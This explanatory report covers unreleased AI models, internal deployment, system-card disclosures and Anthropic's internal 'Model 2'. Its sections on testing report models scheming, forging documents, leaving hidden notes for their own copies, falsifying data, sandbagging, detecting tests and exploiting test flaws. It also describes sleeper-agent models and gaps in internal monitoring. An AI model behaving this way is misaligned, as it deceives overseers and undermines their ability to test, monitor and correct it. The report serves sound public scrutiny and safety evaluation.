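# Unreleased AI models: what developers train and test but do not release, and what is publicly known about it

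## What is an unreleased model, and why does every developer have some?

An unreleased AI model is a trained model that nobody outside the organisation that made it can currently use. The organisation may later sell it, let a few chosen customers use it, keep it for its own engineers or delete it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the other leading AI companies all have unreleased models. So does anyone who has trained a model alone, because getting one that works involves training many others first.

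A model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A program uses the weights to predict what comes next in a piece of text, and training is the long process of adjusting them until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model, copy it or train it further. Outsiders learn about unreleased models from sources that vary in reliability: developers' statements, outside evaluators, press reports based on unnamed sources, and inference.

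The largest American companies keep most of their methods secret, so the clearest account of how a model is made comes from developers who publish theirs. The fullest record is for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage in *Olmo 3* and release the data, the code and the copies of the model saved during training. Their larger model has 32 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, and the big companies surely do some things differently. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same main stages for a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights.

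### Trial runs, the big run and what they leave

Work on a model starts with small experiments called ablations. Engineers take a design that already works, change one thing, train a miniature version and compare the results. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how a company that hosts open models trained one of its own, says, "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." Testing is needed because intuition can be wrong. For instance, adding a lot of scientific papers to the training text can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal material.

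The miniature models take little compute to train. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models that a single researcher built from scratch, each trained on about a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The experiments for the next version used 10 billion tokens, about a hundredth as much. Miniatures often do no better than chance on hard tasks, so Ettinger and colleagues had to devise special measures to identify the promising ones. Each experiment leaves a small trained model that nobody needs once the comparison is over.

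The next step is pretraining, the long general stage on a huge body of text. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, it took about 47 of the project's 56 days on as many as 1,024 high-end chips, including two shorter stages at the end with more selective data and longer documents. In one of those stages, the team trained two copies in parallel, merged them, and continued with only the merged model. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Only some developers publish their base models. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a rival whose finished weights anyone can download, has no released base model.

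During a training run, the computers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint or, in some companies' documents, a snapshot. Without checkpoints, a crash would lose weeks of work, but they have other uses too. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with sudden spikes in the loss, the measure of how wrong the predictions are, partly by rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. Vollmer compared two checkpoints from the middle of a run and found that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, was not the one in the configuration file. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, describes using checkpoints both for testing and as starting points for later training.

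Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, accumulate quickly. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) studies what language models learn at different points in training, using 42 checkpoints from the pretraining of one Olmo 3 model. The last checkpoint from the first stage is from step 1,413,814, and several near the end are a thousand steps apart. If the model's developers saved at that interval throughout, the first stage alone produced about 1,400 checkpoints.

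Some training runs fail outright. Hugging Face restarted the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, after one trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens because the model was doing worse than it should have. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the engineers had split the model across several chips, and a bug started every chip from the same random seed instead of a different one. The first attempt still produced a trained model, though not one that anybody would want to release.

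### Post-training and the versions that lose

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. Ettinger and colleagues first trained their model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. They ran each step several times with different settings and picked from the results.

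A developer can make many models from one base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines thirteen of the smaller Olmo 3 models, a base and twelve models made from it: three successive versions that reason at length, three that answer directly, and six made by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base. The Allen Institute published all thirteen, but a company that sold only the final reasoning model would have left the other twelve unreleased.

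Many developers now also train specialist models. For DeepSeek-V4, engineers trained separate experts in mathematics, coding and other domains, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single general model. The general model attempted tasks itself, and training moved its predictions closer to those of the relevant teacher. This is a form of distillation, which usually means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) names DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Omni as two other model families built in a similar way. Customers need only the general model, so the specialists can stay in-house. Similarly, a company can keep a very large model that is too expensive to serve to millions of people and use it to teach the cheaper models it sells.

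Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) confirms that this frontier developer also has unreleased models. The company uses some models only internally, to produce training data and to score answers during reinforcement learning. It also makes a helpful-only variant of each production model, trained to refuse far less often, so that testers can measure what the model can do. If the ordinary model refuses to discuss a dangerous pathogen, a tester learns little about what someone who stole the weights could get from the model after removing its refusals.

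Safety researchers deliberately make flawed models that nobody would sell. Anthropic lists "model organism exercises" among its evidence on sabotage; the name comes from biology, where a model organism is an animal bred for study. In these exercises, a researcher gives a model a hidden bad habit and checks whether the company's tests can find it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on models kept inside companies, describes well-known "sleeper agent" models from 2024 that passed safety tests and misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared.

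Even the model a developer chooses to release may change before the public gets it. Vollmer trained the larger of the two models with an extra memory of 1.77 billion weights, found that the model had learned not to use it, and removed it before release. The version with the memory is also an unreleased model.

### Testing, internal deployment and release

When a developer has a promising candidate, it tests the model and sometimes lets outside organisations test it too. People and programs give the model tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves, and nobody depends on the answers. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for real work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal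 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that an internally deployed system is performing tasks and generating value, unlike a tool still in development.

Testing a model and using it for work can overlap. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher. None thought it could. The company says they based their answers partly on using earlier checkpoints, so staff had been working with versions that never went on sale.

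Developers normally deploy a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic writes that it made Opus 4.6, like its other frontier models, available to its own staff before customers. Stix and colleagues, citing OpenAI, write that GPT-4 was available inside that company for six months before the public could use it.

AI systems used inside the company differ from those used outside it mostly in their safeguards and access. Developers train a public chatbot to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and log access through a fixed interface. Kwon and Casper write that an internal system may instead be allowed to read the company's private code, write some of it, start training runs and call on other AI systems. An employee may also be able to change its standing instructions. In February 2026 Anthropic was using Opus 4.6 in research, model training and security, both with and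 without a human operator.

It is harder to establish how weak the safeguards on internal models are. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use helpful-only models for research and development, but Anthropic says it generally doesn't use its own for coding or ordinary advice and keeps them for safety tests and related work. Anthropic also reports that, for more than 90% of employees, an automated supervisor runs on at least a tenth of the code edits and commands its models make. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their own picture of internal systems is speculative because outsiders lack insight into them. It is therefore reasonable to expect fewer safeguards on internal models, though the details will vary by company and model.

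A setting meant for insiders can reach many people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a later risk report by the company, describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the filters that stop a model helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors rather than Anthropic had vetted them.

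A developer can release a model to a few customers while keeping it from everyone else. In March 2026, after a leak, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was testing its most capable model yet with a small group of early customers, and called this standard practice in the industry. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that in April the company restricted the model, Claude Mythos, to a handful of large technology and Wall Street firms, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By late May, Anthropic was planning to offer models of that level to every customer.

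### Four groups, and the trouble with counting

It helps to sort all these models by why the public doesn't have them.

By-products of a released model are by far the most numerous kind of unreleased model. They include trial models, base models, checkpoints, specialist teachers, helpful-only variants and losing candidates. Most are weaker than the released model or nearly the same as it.

Research models never meant for release include deliberately flawed models and experiments that aren't aimed at a product. For example, Anthropic trains many "exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release, according to its statement in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

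Some models are unreleased only for a time, or only to most people. GPT-4 was unreleased during its six months inside OpenAI. Claude Gov, a version of Claude that refuses fewer requests in national security work, is unavailable to most people because its users need at least a Secret clearance.

Withheld or abandoned models are those that might have become products but did not. The first attempt at SmolLM3, for example, was abandoned. A developer can also keep a finished model in-house because it is more valuable there. AI Frontiers gives the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant trained on Google's private data and available only to its engineers.

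A model can move between groups, and its group depends on the developer's intentions, which outsiders may not know. A large model built to train smaller ones is a by-product, but the same model would count as withheld if the company had meant to sell it and then decided not to. A research model can also turn out good enough to sell.

Suppose a company releases one assistant. The numbers here are invented, though none is extravagant next to the published cases.

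| What the company also has | Number | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial models | 40 | By-product |
| Saved checkpoints from the main run | 150 | By-product |
| Base model | 1 | By-product |
| Specialists used as teachers | 8 | By-product |
| Post-training candidates that lost | 12 | By-product |
| Helpful-only variant | 1 | By-product |
| Deliberately flawed models | 3 | Research |
| Larger model, due out in six months | 1 | Released later |
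| Pretraining run stopped by a bug | 1 | Abandoned |

The number of unreleased models this company has depends on what is counted. It has 217 if every saved file counts, 67 if checkpoints are left out, and 14 if only models that could do the product's job count (the losing candidates, the helpful-only variant and the larger model). Only one is better than what the public has now, and in six months none will be.

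Real disclosures run into the same problem. Anthropic's February report lists all released Claude models, in nineteen entries. Its inventory of the models Anthropic runs groups those used only internally into one row, without a number. The inventory covers only models in service, so a checkpoint in storage would not appear. This is a sensible way to report on risk, but it means outsiders can't tell how many unreleased models Anthropic has. It also means that a claim that some company has "dozens of secret models" may be true but nearly meaningless.

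### Why people outside care

Most of the 217 files are of no concern. The concern is about the few that are at least as capable as the public models, starting with the danger they pose inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argues that testing before release suits cars and toys because the buyer is the person at risk, but a powerful model can do damage without ever being sold. Spies or criminals might steal the weights, an employee might misuse the model, or an AI agent working inside the company might pursue some aim of its own and sabotage the research it was meant to help with. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these if staff have been using the model for months. METR adds that a company can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but the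 weights can be stolen for as long as the file exists.

People dispute how large the danger is at present, and the main published estimates come from the developers themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Axios reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

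Companies may also keep models unreleased for commercial reasons. A model that speeds up AI research is very valuable to its developer, and selling access would speed up competitors' research too. In 2025, Stix and colleagues expected that companies would therefore begin to hold back their best systems, possibly permanently. They point to Safe Superintelligence, which has announced one goal and one product, and infer that it will keep everything it builds before that product internal. But a model that nobody can buy brings in no revenue, and training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic moved quickly to sell Mythos-class models once it thought its safeguards were good enough, which suggests that it valued customers more than secrecy.

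Unreleased models also limit what the public can know about the state of AI. Once a model is released, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, whether or not the developer wants them to. Kwon and Casper note that internal deployment produces none of these signals, yet it shapes future public models because companies use today's internal models to build them. METR gives the example of a private image generator that can produce a convincing photograph of anything. If people know it exists, they can start distrusting photographs before somebody misuses it.

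Openness also has drawbacks. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from theft. AI Frontiers suggests that security firms could use the delay before release to find and fix weaknesses with the newest models before attackers have anything comparable. Project Glasswing did roughly this, and it required Anthropic to disclose publicly that the model existed.

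## What do system cards reveal about the versions tested before release?

A system card is the document an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Recent cards can run to hundreds of pages, nearly all about the released model. But developers also test checkpoints and variants they never release, and some of those results appear in the card, usually with a short note on which version produced them. These notes are the most detailed public evidence of unreleased versions. The developer writes them, and even outside testers' findings are often available only in the developer's summary.

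### The default version and the exceptions

Anthropic's system cards state near the beginning which version the tests used. Typically, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May, states that every result comes from the final snapshot with its safeguards on unless otherwise specified. Any results from unreleased versions are therefore among the exceptions, most of which are in the chapters on dangerous capabilities and on alignment, which is how far a model behaves as its developer intends.

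Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, gives the clearest account of how the company uses these other versions. Anthropic tested "multiple" snapshots with safety training, "multiple" helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate for catastrophic risks. If "multiple" means at least two, the company tested at least four unreleased versions of Opus 4.6, though the true number could be much higher.

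Some snapshots did better on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others did better on hacking or on working without supervision. Anthropic counted every snapshot's scores, and for many of the dangerous-capability tests it reports the score of whichever snapshot did best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one snapshot scores 60 in biology and 40 in hacking, another scores 45 and 55, and the released model scores 50 and 50. The assessment would use 60 and 55, although no single model achieved both.

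This is a sensible way to judge danger because it is more likely to overstate the released model's abilities than to understate them. However, it makes the card a poor guide to how the released model compares with the versions Anthropic discarded, because a high biology score may come from a snapshot that customers cannot use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview was the company's first for a model without a general release. Only selected partners received the model. Early signs in training suggested that it would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, to reduce the chance that it would damage the company's own systems. The card also gives a date that cards often omit: the first early version became available to staff on February 24, six weeks before the card came out on April 7. The alignment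 chapter describes some reckless actions by early internal versions, which even the partners never received.

In its risk report from the same month, Anthropic wrote that none of its internal-only models had capabilities beyond those of Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6. The claim could have been true when Anthropic wrote it, since the report is dated only "February 2026" and its inventory of models may have been finished before the 24th. But anyone who relied on that inventory in early March would have been wrong about what Anthropic's staff were using.

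### One model, two configurations

The version tested can also differ from the version released even when the weights are identical. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one set of weights sold in two configurations. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 is for everyone and has classifiers, which are programs that detect risky topics such as hacking and biology. When a classifier detects one in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user.

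Which configuration Anthropic tested makes little difference in most subjects but a large one in hacking. Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on hacking, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 often handles those tasks. The public can therefore use the new model, but not its hacking ability.

Anthropic decided case by case which configuration to test and labelled each result. Two days after publication, the company corrected figures in three sections that had been labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

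Anthropic listed the correction in the card's change log, which is worth reading in any card. The same entry records that the company had changed a safeguard meant to stop people using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models, and had rewritten the card to match. Except for some material kept in the model welfare chapter, the current card describes the new safeguard rather than the one in place on the first day.

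Other changes affect only the scores, not the model. In March, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 83.97% to 83.73% after it used better checks and found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes.

### Variants that the cards passed over

Some variants get no card of their own. The February risk report contains alignment results for two of them, the helpful-only variant of Anthropic's main model and Claude Gov, the version for national security work. Anthropic says it had not published these results before.

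The first is a version of Opus 4.5 according to the passage's introduction, but of Opus 4.6 according to the heading and findings. The discrepancy is most likely a slip, since a helpful-only Opus 4.5 also took part, as the investigator that questioned the model being tested.

The helpful-only model almost never refused, even when its instructions told it to refuse. The few refusals involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights. Anthropic saw modest increases in deception, self-preservation and signs of intent to sabotage, all within the very low range of its recent models. The model was also significantly more willing to play along when its instructions said it had already copied its own weights out of the company.

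The main worry was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. If the helpful-only model hid its abilities, the ordinary model would look safer than it is. Anthropic found no legible evidence of sandbagging, but says it is hard to test for directly in many subjects.

The Claude Gov model in the report is a lightly retrained Claude Sonnet 4.5. It cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended. Measures of deception and sabotage hardly changed. Because of technical limits, Anthropic used a somewhat simpler test setup than for Opus 4.6. It also removed two passages to protect intellectual property.

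These brief assessments rely only on automated conversations, but they are still more than most variants get. In the inventory at the end of the report, Anthropic lists the alignment of its other Claude Gov models as "unknown", and describes models that it or its customers have fine-tuned as "not evaluated".

### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

Information about the versions tested is scattered through the chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) rather than listed in one place, and some of it appears only in passing.

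Refusals make one result in the biology chapter hard to interpret. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI's threshold for concern is 80%, the experts' score. Astra scored 63% but refused many of the questions, and it would score 90% if every refusal counted as a correct answer. Its real ability is presumably between the two scores, so it could be on either side of the threshold. Testing a helpful-only model would narrow the range.

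OpenAI used a helpful-only model for harder biology tests of whether a model could help an expert create a new threat. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting which animal cells certain bat viruses could enter (0.45 against 0.42), but slightly worse at predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Neither model reached OpenAI's thresholds, so refusals probably hid little of the ordinary model's ability on these tests.

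SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested four versions of Astra: a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. Its scores for virology knowledge come from the pre-release checkpoint. The helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of the original performance when rebuilding published biological AI models. Listing both results under "GPT-6 Astra" would therefore combine results from two different versions.

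While explaining a flaw in a test it is retiring, OpenAI inadvertently revealed that it had run the test on several checkpoints, whose scores it doesn't report. The test asks a model which of five designed proteins will bind to a target, without telling it that only one does. OpenAI noticed that "some interim model checkpoints" had worked this out because the name of a setting included the words "single_true".

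A company can also test a setting it doesn't plan to offer. Astra normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and monitoring programs can read that reasoning. OpenAI also tested Astra with the reasoning switched off, an option it says it doesn't currently plan to offer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without written reasoning. Astra scored 30.9 minutes on the institute's scale of problem length, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

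OpenAI says less than Anthropic did about when internal use began. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was restricted at first before it became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI gives no dates for these steps, so outsiders can't work out how long staff had the model before the public did.

Comparisons with older models also need care. OpenAI warns that its figures for them may come from later versions than the ones it first released. The tests change too. The original card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of attempts, while an appendix added on September 22 reports 7.3% on a slightly updated test.

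### Two cases where the tested model was not the released one

Two cases from 2024 and 2025 show how much can depend on the version.

Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for the model, Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally" because the snapshot schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful. The snapshot had tried to write self-spreading malicious programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

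Anthropic replied in the same card that the early snapshot had a serious problem with obeying harmful instructions, which it had since reduced. Many of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal no matter what, which would have brought out this problem. Apollo's advice against deployment applied to the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, not the version Anthropic released. Anthropic based its confidence in the released version on its own similar tests of later snapshots.

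An unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 scored higher than the released one in ARC Prize's tests on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. In December 2024, ARC Prize, a non-profit, announced that a preview version had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize then tested the released version, which scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one.

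OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April was a different model from the preview that made headlines in December. The released model used less computing at every setting and was tuned for use in products. The preview, unlike the released model, had also been trained on some of the public ARC-AGI puzzles. Extra computing and practice on similar puzzles could explain much of the gap between the two models' scores, so the gap does not show that OpenAI kept a generally smarter o3 for itself.

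### How long outside testers had

Outside testers often receive an early checkpoint because the final version may not exist until shortly before release. Anyone who needs two weeks for testing has to start on an earlier version. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published access times up to April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research and a person made spot checks and corrections, so individual entries may contain errors. The table shows some of these times, with Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra added from OpenAI's card.

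| Model and release date | Outside tester | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
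| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. None of the testing periods in the table is that long. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release.

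There are too few cases to infer a trend. Many companies do not publish testing times, and different testers do different work. The published figures can also differ. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card lists 15 days for METR's work, while METR's report lists three weeks.

Short access can prevent a formal assessment. According to the *Timelines*, Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26, before the February 5 release. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. A reader who sees Apollo's name in the system card's table of contents might assume that it had approved the model.

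Apollo reported results for GPT-6 Astra, using what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version". In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because time was limited and, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's output stated in about half of the samples that it was being tested. The UK institute also ran short of time and could not finish testing how easily Astra could escape monitoring while working as an agent.

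Google DeepMind has published less of this information. Its only entry in the *Timelines* is from 2024, when outside groups had black-box access to a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", meaning they could send the model prompts and read its answers but not look inside it. Google also published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, about three weeks after making the model available to the public as an experimental release in March 2025.

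| Company | Unreleased versions disclosed | What outside testers used | Time they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4.6, 2026) | Several safety-trained and several helpful-only snapshots | Apollo had two checkpoints | 3 working days for the UK institute, a one-week window for its US counterpart |
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | Interim, near-final and helpful-only checkpoints | Apollo had a near-final version; SecureBio had four versions | 3 days for Apollo |
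| Google DeepMind (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024) | A checkpoint from February 2024 | The same checkpoint, through black-box access | "A number of weeks" |

The Google row is two years older than the others, so it isn't a fair measure of what the company does now.

### What a card leaves out

Even a detailed card omits much about unreleased versions. None of the 2026 cards discussed here gives the model's size or training compute in its section on training. Anthropic and OpenAI mention discarded checkpoints when a test result depends on them, but they don't say how many candidates they trained or why they chose the one they released. OpenAI also describes its chapter on safeguards against the most severe risks as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers.

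A developer can release a product without running a full set of tests on it. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it had not repeated its safety tests on GPT-5 Thinking Pro, a version of GPT-5 Thinking that spends more computing on each answer, because it considered the existing results a good enough guide. That may well have been reasonable, but the o3 results show that extra computing can change a score considerably.

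The largest gap in system cards concerns models that are never released, because companies normally write a card for a release. Anthropic, for example, publishes one with each major release. If a company trains a model, uses it internally for a year and deletes it, there is normally no card. A later card might mention the model if it helped to produce or test the new one, but the absence of a mention would not show that no such model existed. Anthropic published a card for Mythos Preview, which had no general release, but it was giving the model to partners and had announced it publicly. If Anthropic had kept the model for staff alone, it would not have had its usual reason to write a card, and outsiders would have had to rely on the company's periodic risk reports.

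## What has Anthropic disclosed about a stronger model it does not plan to release?

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, which revealed that its staff were using a model somewhat stronger than any it had released. Anthropic writes these reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its own safety commitments. The 186-page report covers events up to July 15 and discusses two unreleased models, "Model 1" and the stronger "Model 2". This is the best-documented case of a developer keeping a better model to itself, although almost all the evidence comes from the developer.

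### The two models

Model 1 is broadly similar in capability to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, according to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely, even among its own staff. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) calls both Model 1 and Model 2 "successors" to Mythos 5, which overstates Model 1's advance.

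Anthropic describes Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable", in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic calls it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but says the gain is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) compared Model 2 to a hidden nuclear weapon in the title of *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), though the article describes the lead over Mythos 5 as modest.

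Anthropic's staff use both Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work (multi-step tasks the model carries out by itself) and generating data. SiliconANGLE specifies that the data includes training data, so Model 2 may influence later public models. Claude models now write the great majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production codebase. Anthropic thinks AI has sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. These figures cover all its models, and Model 2's share is not public.

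The report says, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the many "exploratory versions" it routinely trains without intending to release them.

This statement explains how Model 2 could exist without a launch date. It does less to explain why Anthropic's engineers were relying on the model for their daily work, because "exploratory" suggests an experiment. Perhaps Model 2 began as an experiment and turned out to be useful.

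### How much better is Model 2?

Two of the published measurements compare Model 2 with earlier models. One is a capability index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. Anthropic adapted it from an index by the research group Epoch AI. A correction to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview distinguishes this "internal fork" from Epoch's public leaderboard, so scores from the two are not interchangeable.

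Model 2 is about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index. Lü Qian, a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) that the estimate rests on limited data and has a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points with only about a month of progress. Xinzhiyuan gives exact scores that match the 1.5-point gap and credits them to a social media user called prinz.

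The other measurement is CoBench, which tests whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. It consists of 449 real, already solved problems from the company's research and development, and the model has to find the root cause of each. For example, it might have to work out why a training run suddenly slowed down. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably.

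| Model | Capability index | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |

If every problem counts equally, Model 2 solved about 282 of the 449 and Mythos 5 about 226. Chance could explain why Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the older Mythos Preview, but is very unlikely to explain the 56-problem gap between Model 2 and Mythos 5. Model 2's 8-point lead over Mythos Preview is probably overstated, because removing the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably lowers its score more than the other models' scores.

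Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85%. Lü and Mowshowitz also describe 85% as a threshold for full replacement, though Xinzhiyuan reports it as the score of Anthropic's human researchers. Model 2 would need to solve about another 100 problems to reach 85%. Even that score wouldn't show that a model could do a researcher's whole job, because the test is about finding the cause of problems somebody has already noticed and doesn't cover deciding what to work on. Anthropic concludes that its models have not replaced its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

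Model 2 is barely ahead on the general index and well ahead on Anthropic's own problems. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not try to give it a full range of general skills. He also presumes that it is several releases ahead for internal purposes, because Anthropic compared it with the very large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That seems too strong, since Anthropic said the new gain was smaller than that jump, which sets only an upper limit. A model that is slightly better overall and unusually good at Anthropic's own work would fit all the published evidence.

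### How Anthropic judged the risk

Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before giving it to staff, as it had done with Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic first allowed a limited deployment in parts of the company with better controls. These internal reviews are much shorter than those before a public release and consist mostly of discussions among the main people involved. They also rely mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints. Mowshowitz welcomes the reviews but argues that if internal use poses the greatest danger, the main review should come before it.

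Once staff have access to a model, Anthropic uses older models to monitor it. Opus 4.6 reads the output of most internal users' sessions in which the model reasons at length, though it reads only a sample of some kinds of traffic. Opus 4.8 reads both the instructions and the output in a quarter of the cases where the most common coding tools might take a consequential action. Further filters pick out the most worrying cases, and people review about 50 a week.

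Anthropic acknowledges gaps in this system, including some simple ways to turn the monitoring off. It asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, and neither answer included the ones Anthropic was worried about. This is mildly reassuring, but a model concealing the gaps to keep them open would presumably give the same answer.

The "low" rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic raised because of cybersecurity incidents rather than Model 2's capabilities, covers Mythos 5 and Model 2 together. Part of its argument that the risk is low goes roughly as follows:

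1. Earlier Claude models showed no severe misalignment across a wide range of situations.
2. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and Model 2 in similar ways, so they should behave similarly.
3. Models are unlikely to be good at hiding their intentions, so monitoring and testing would probably have revealed a severe problem.

The second step is less reliable for Model 2 than for any earlier model, because the evidence comes from less capable models. Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion, assuming Model 2 is like other Claudes in this respect. The third step matters even more, because several other parts of the argument would fail without it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy", but notes that unknown risks are hard to reason about at all.

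A separate rating covers automated research, the danger that AI speeds up AI development too much for people to handle. It remains "low", but Anthropic is less confident in it than before because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Axios presents this loss of confidence as a comment on Model 2, which could leave readers thinking that Anthropic had found the model itself unusually hard to assess. SiliconANGLE, Xinzhiyuan and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, connect it to the automated-research rating instead.

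### What Anthropic has kept to itself

Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed Model 2's size, its training compute or how it made the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from a new pretraining run or from further training of Mythos 5. Almost the only clue is the claim that its training resembled that of earlier models, which fits either possibility.

The dates are also vague. In February, Anthropic wrote that none of its internal-only models went beyond Opus 4.6, so Model 2 presumably entered use between then and July 15. Staff were using it heavily by July, which suggests they had already had it for some time. The public learned about it at least a month after staff did because of the gap between the report's cut-off and its publication.

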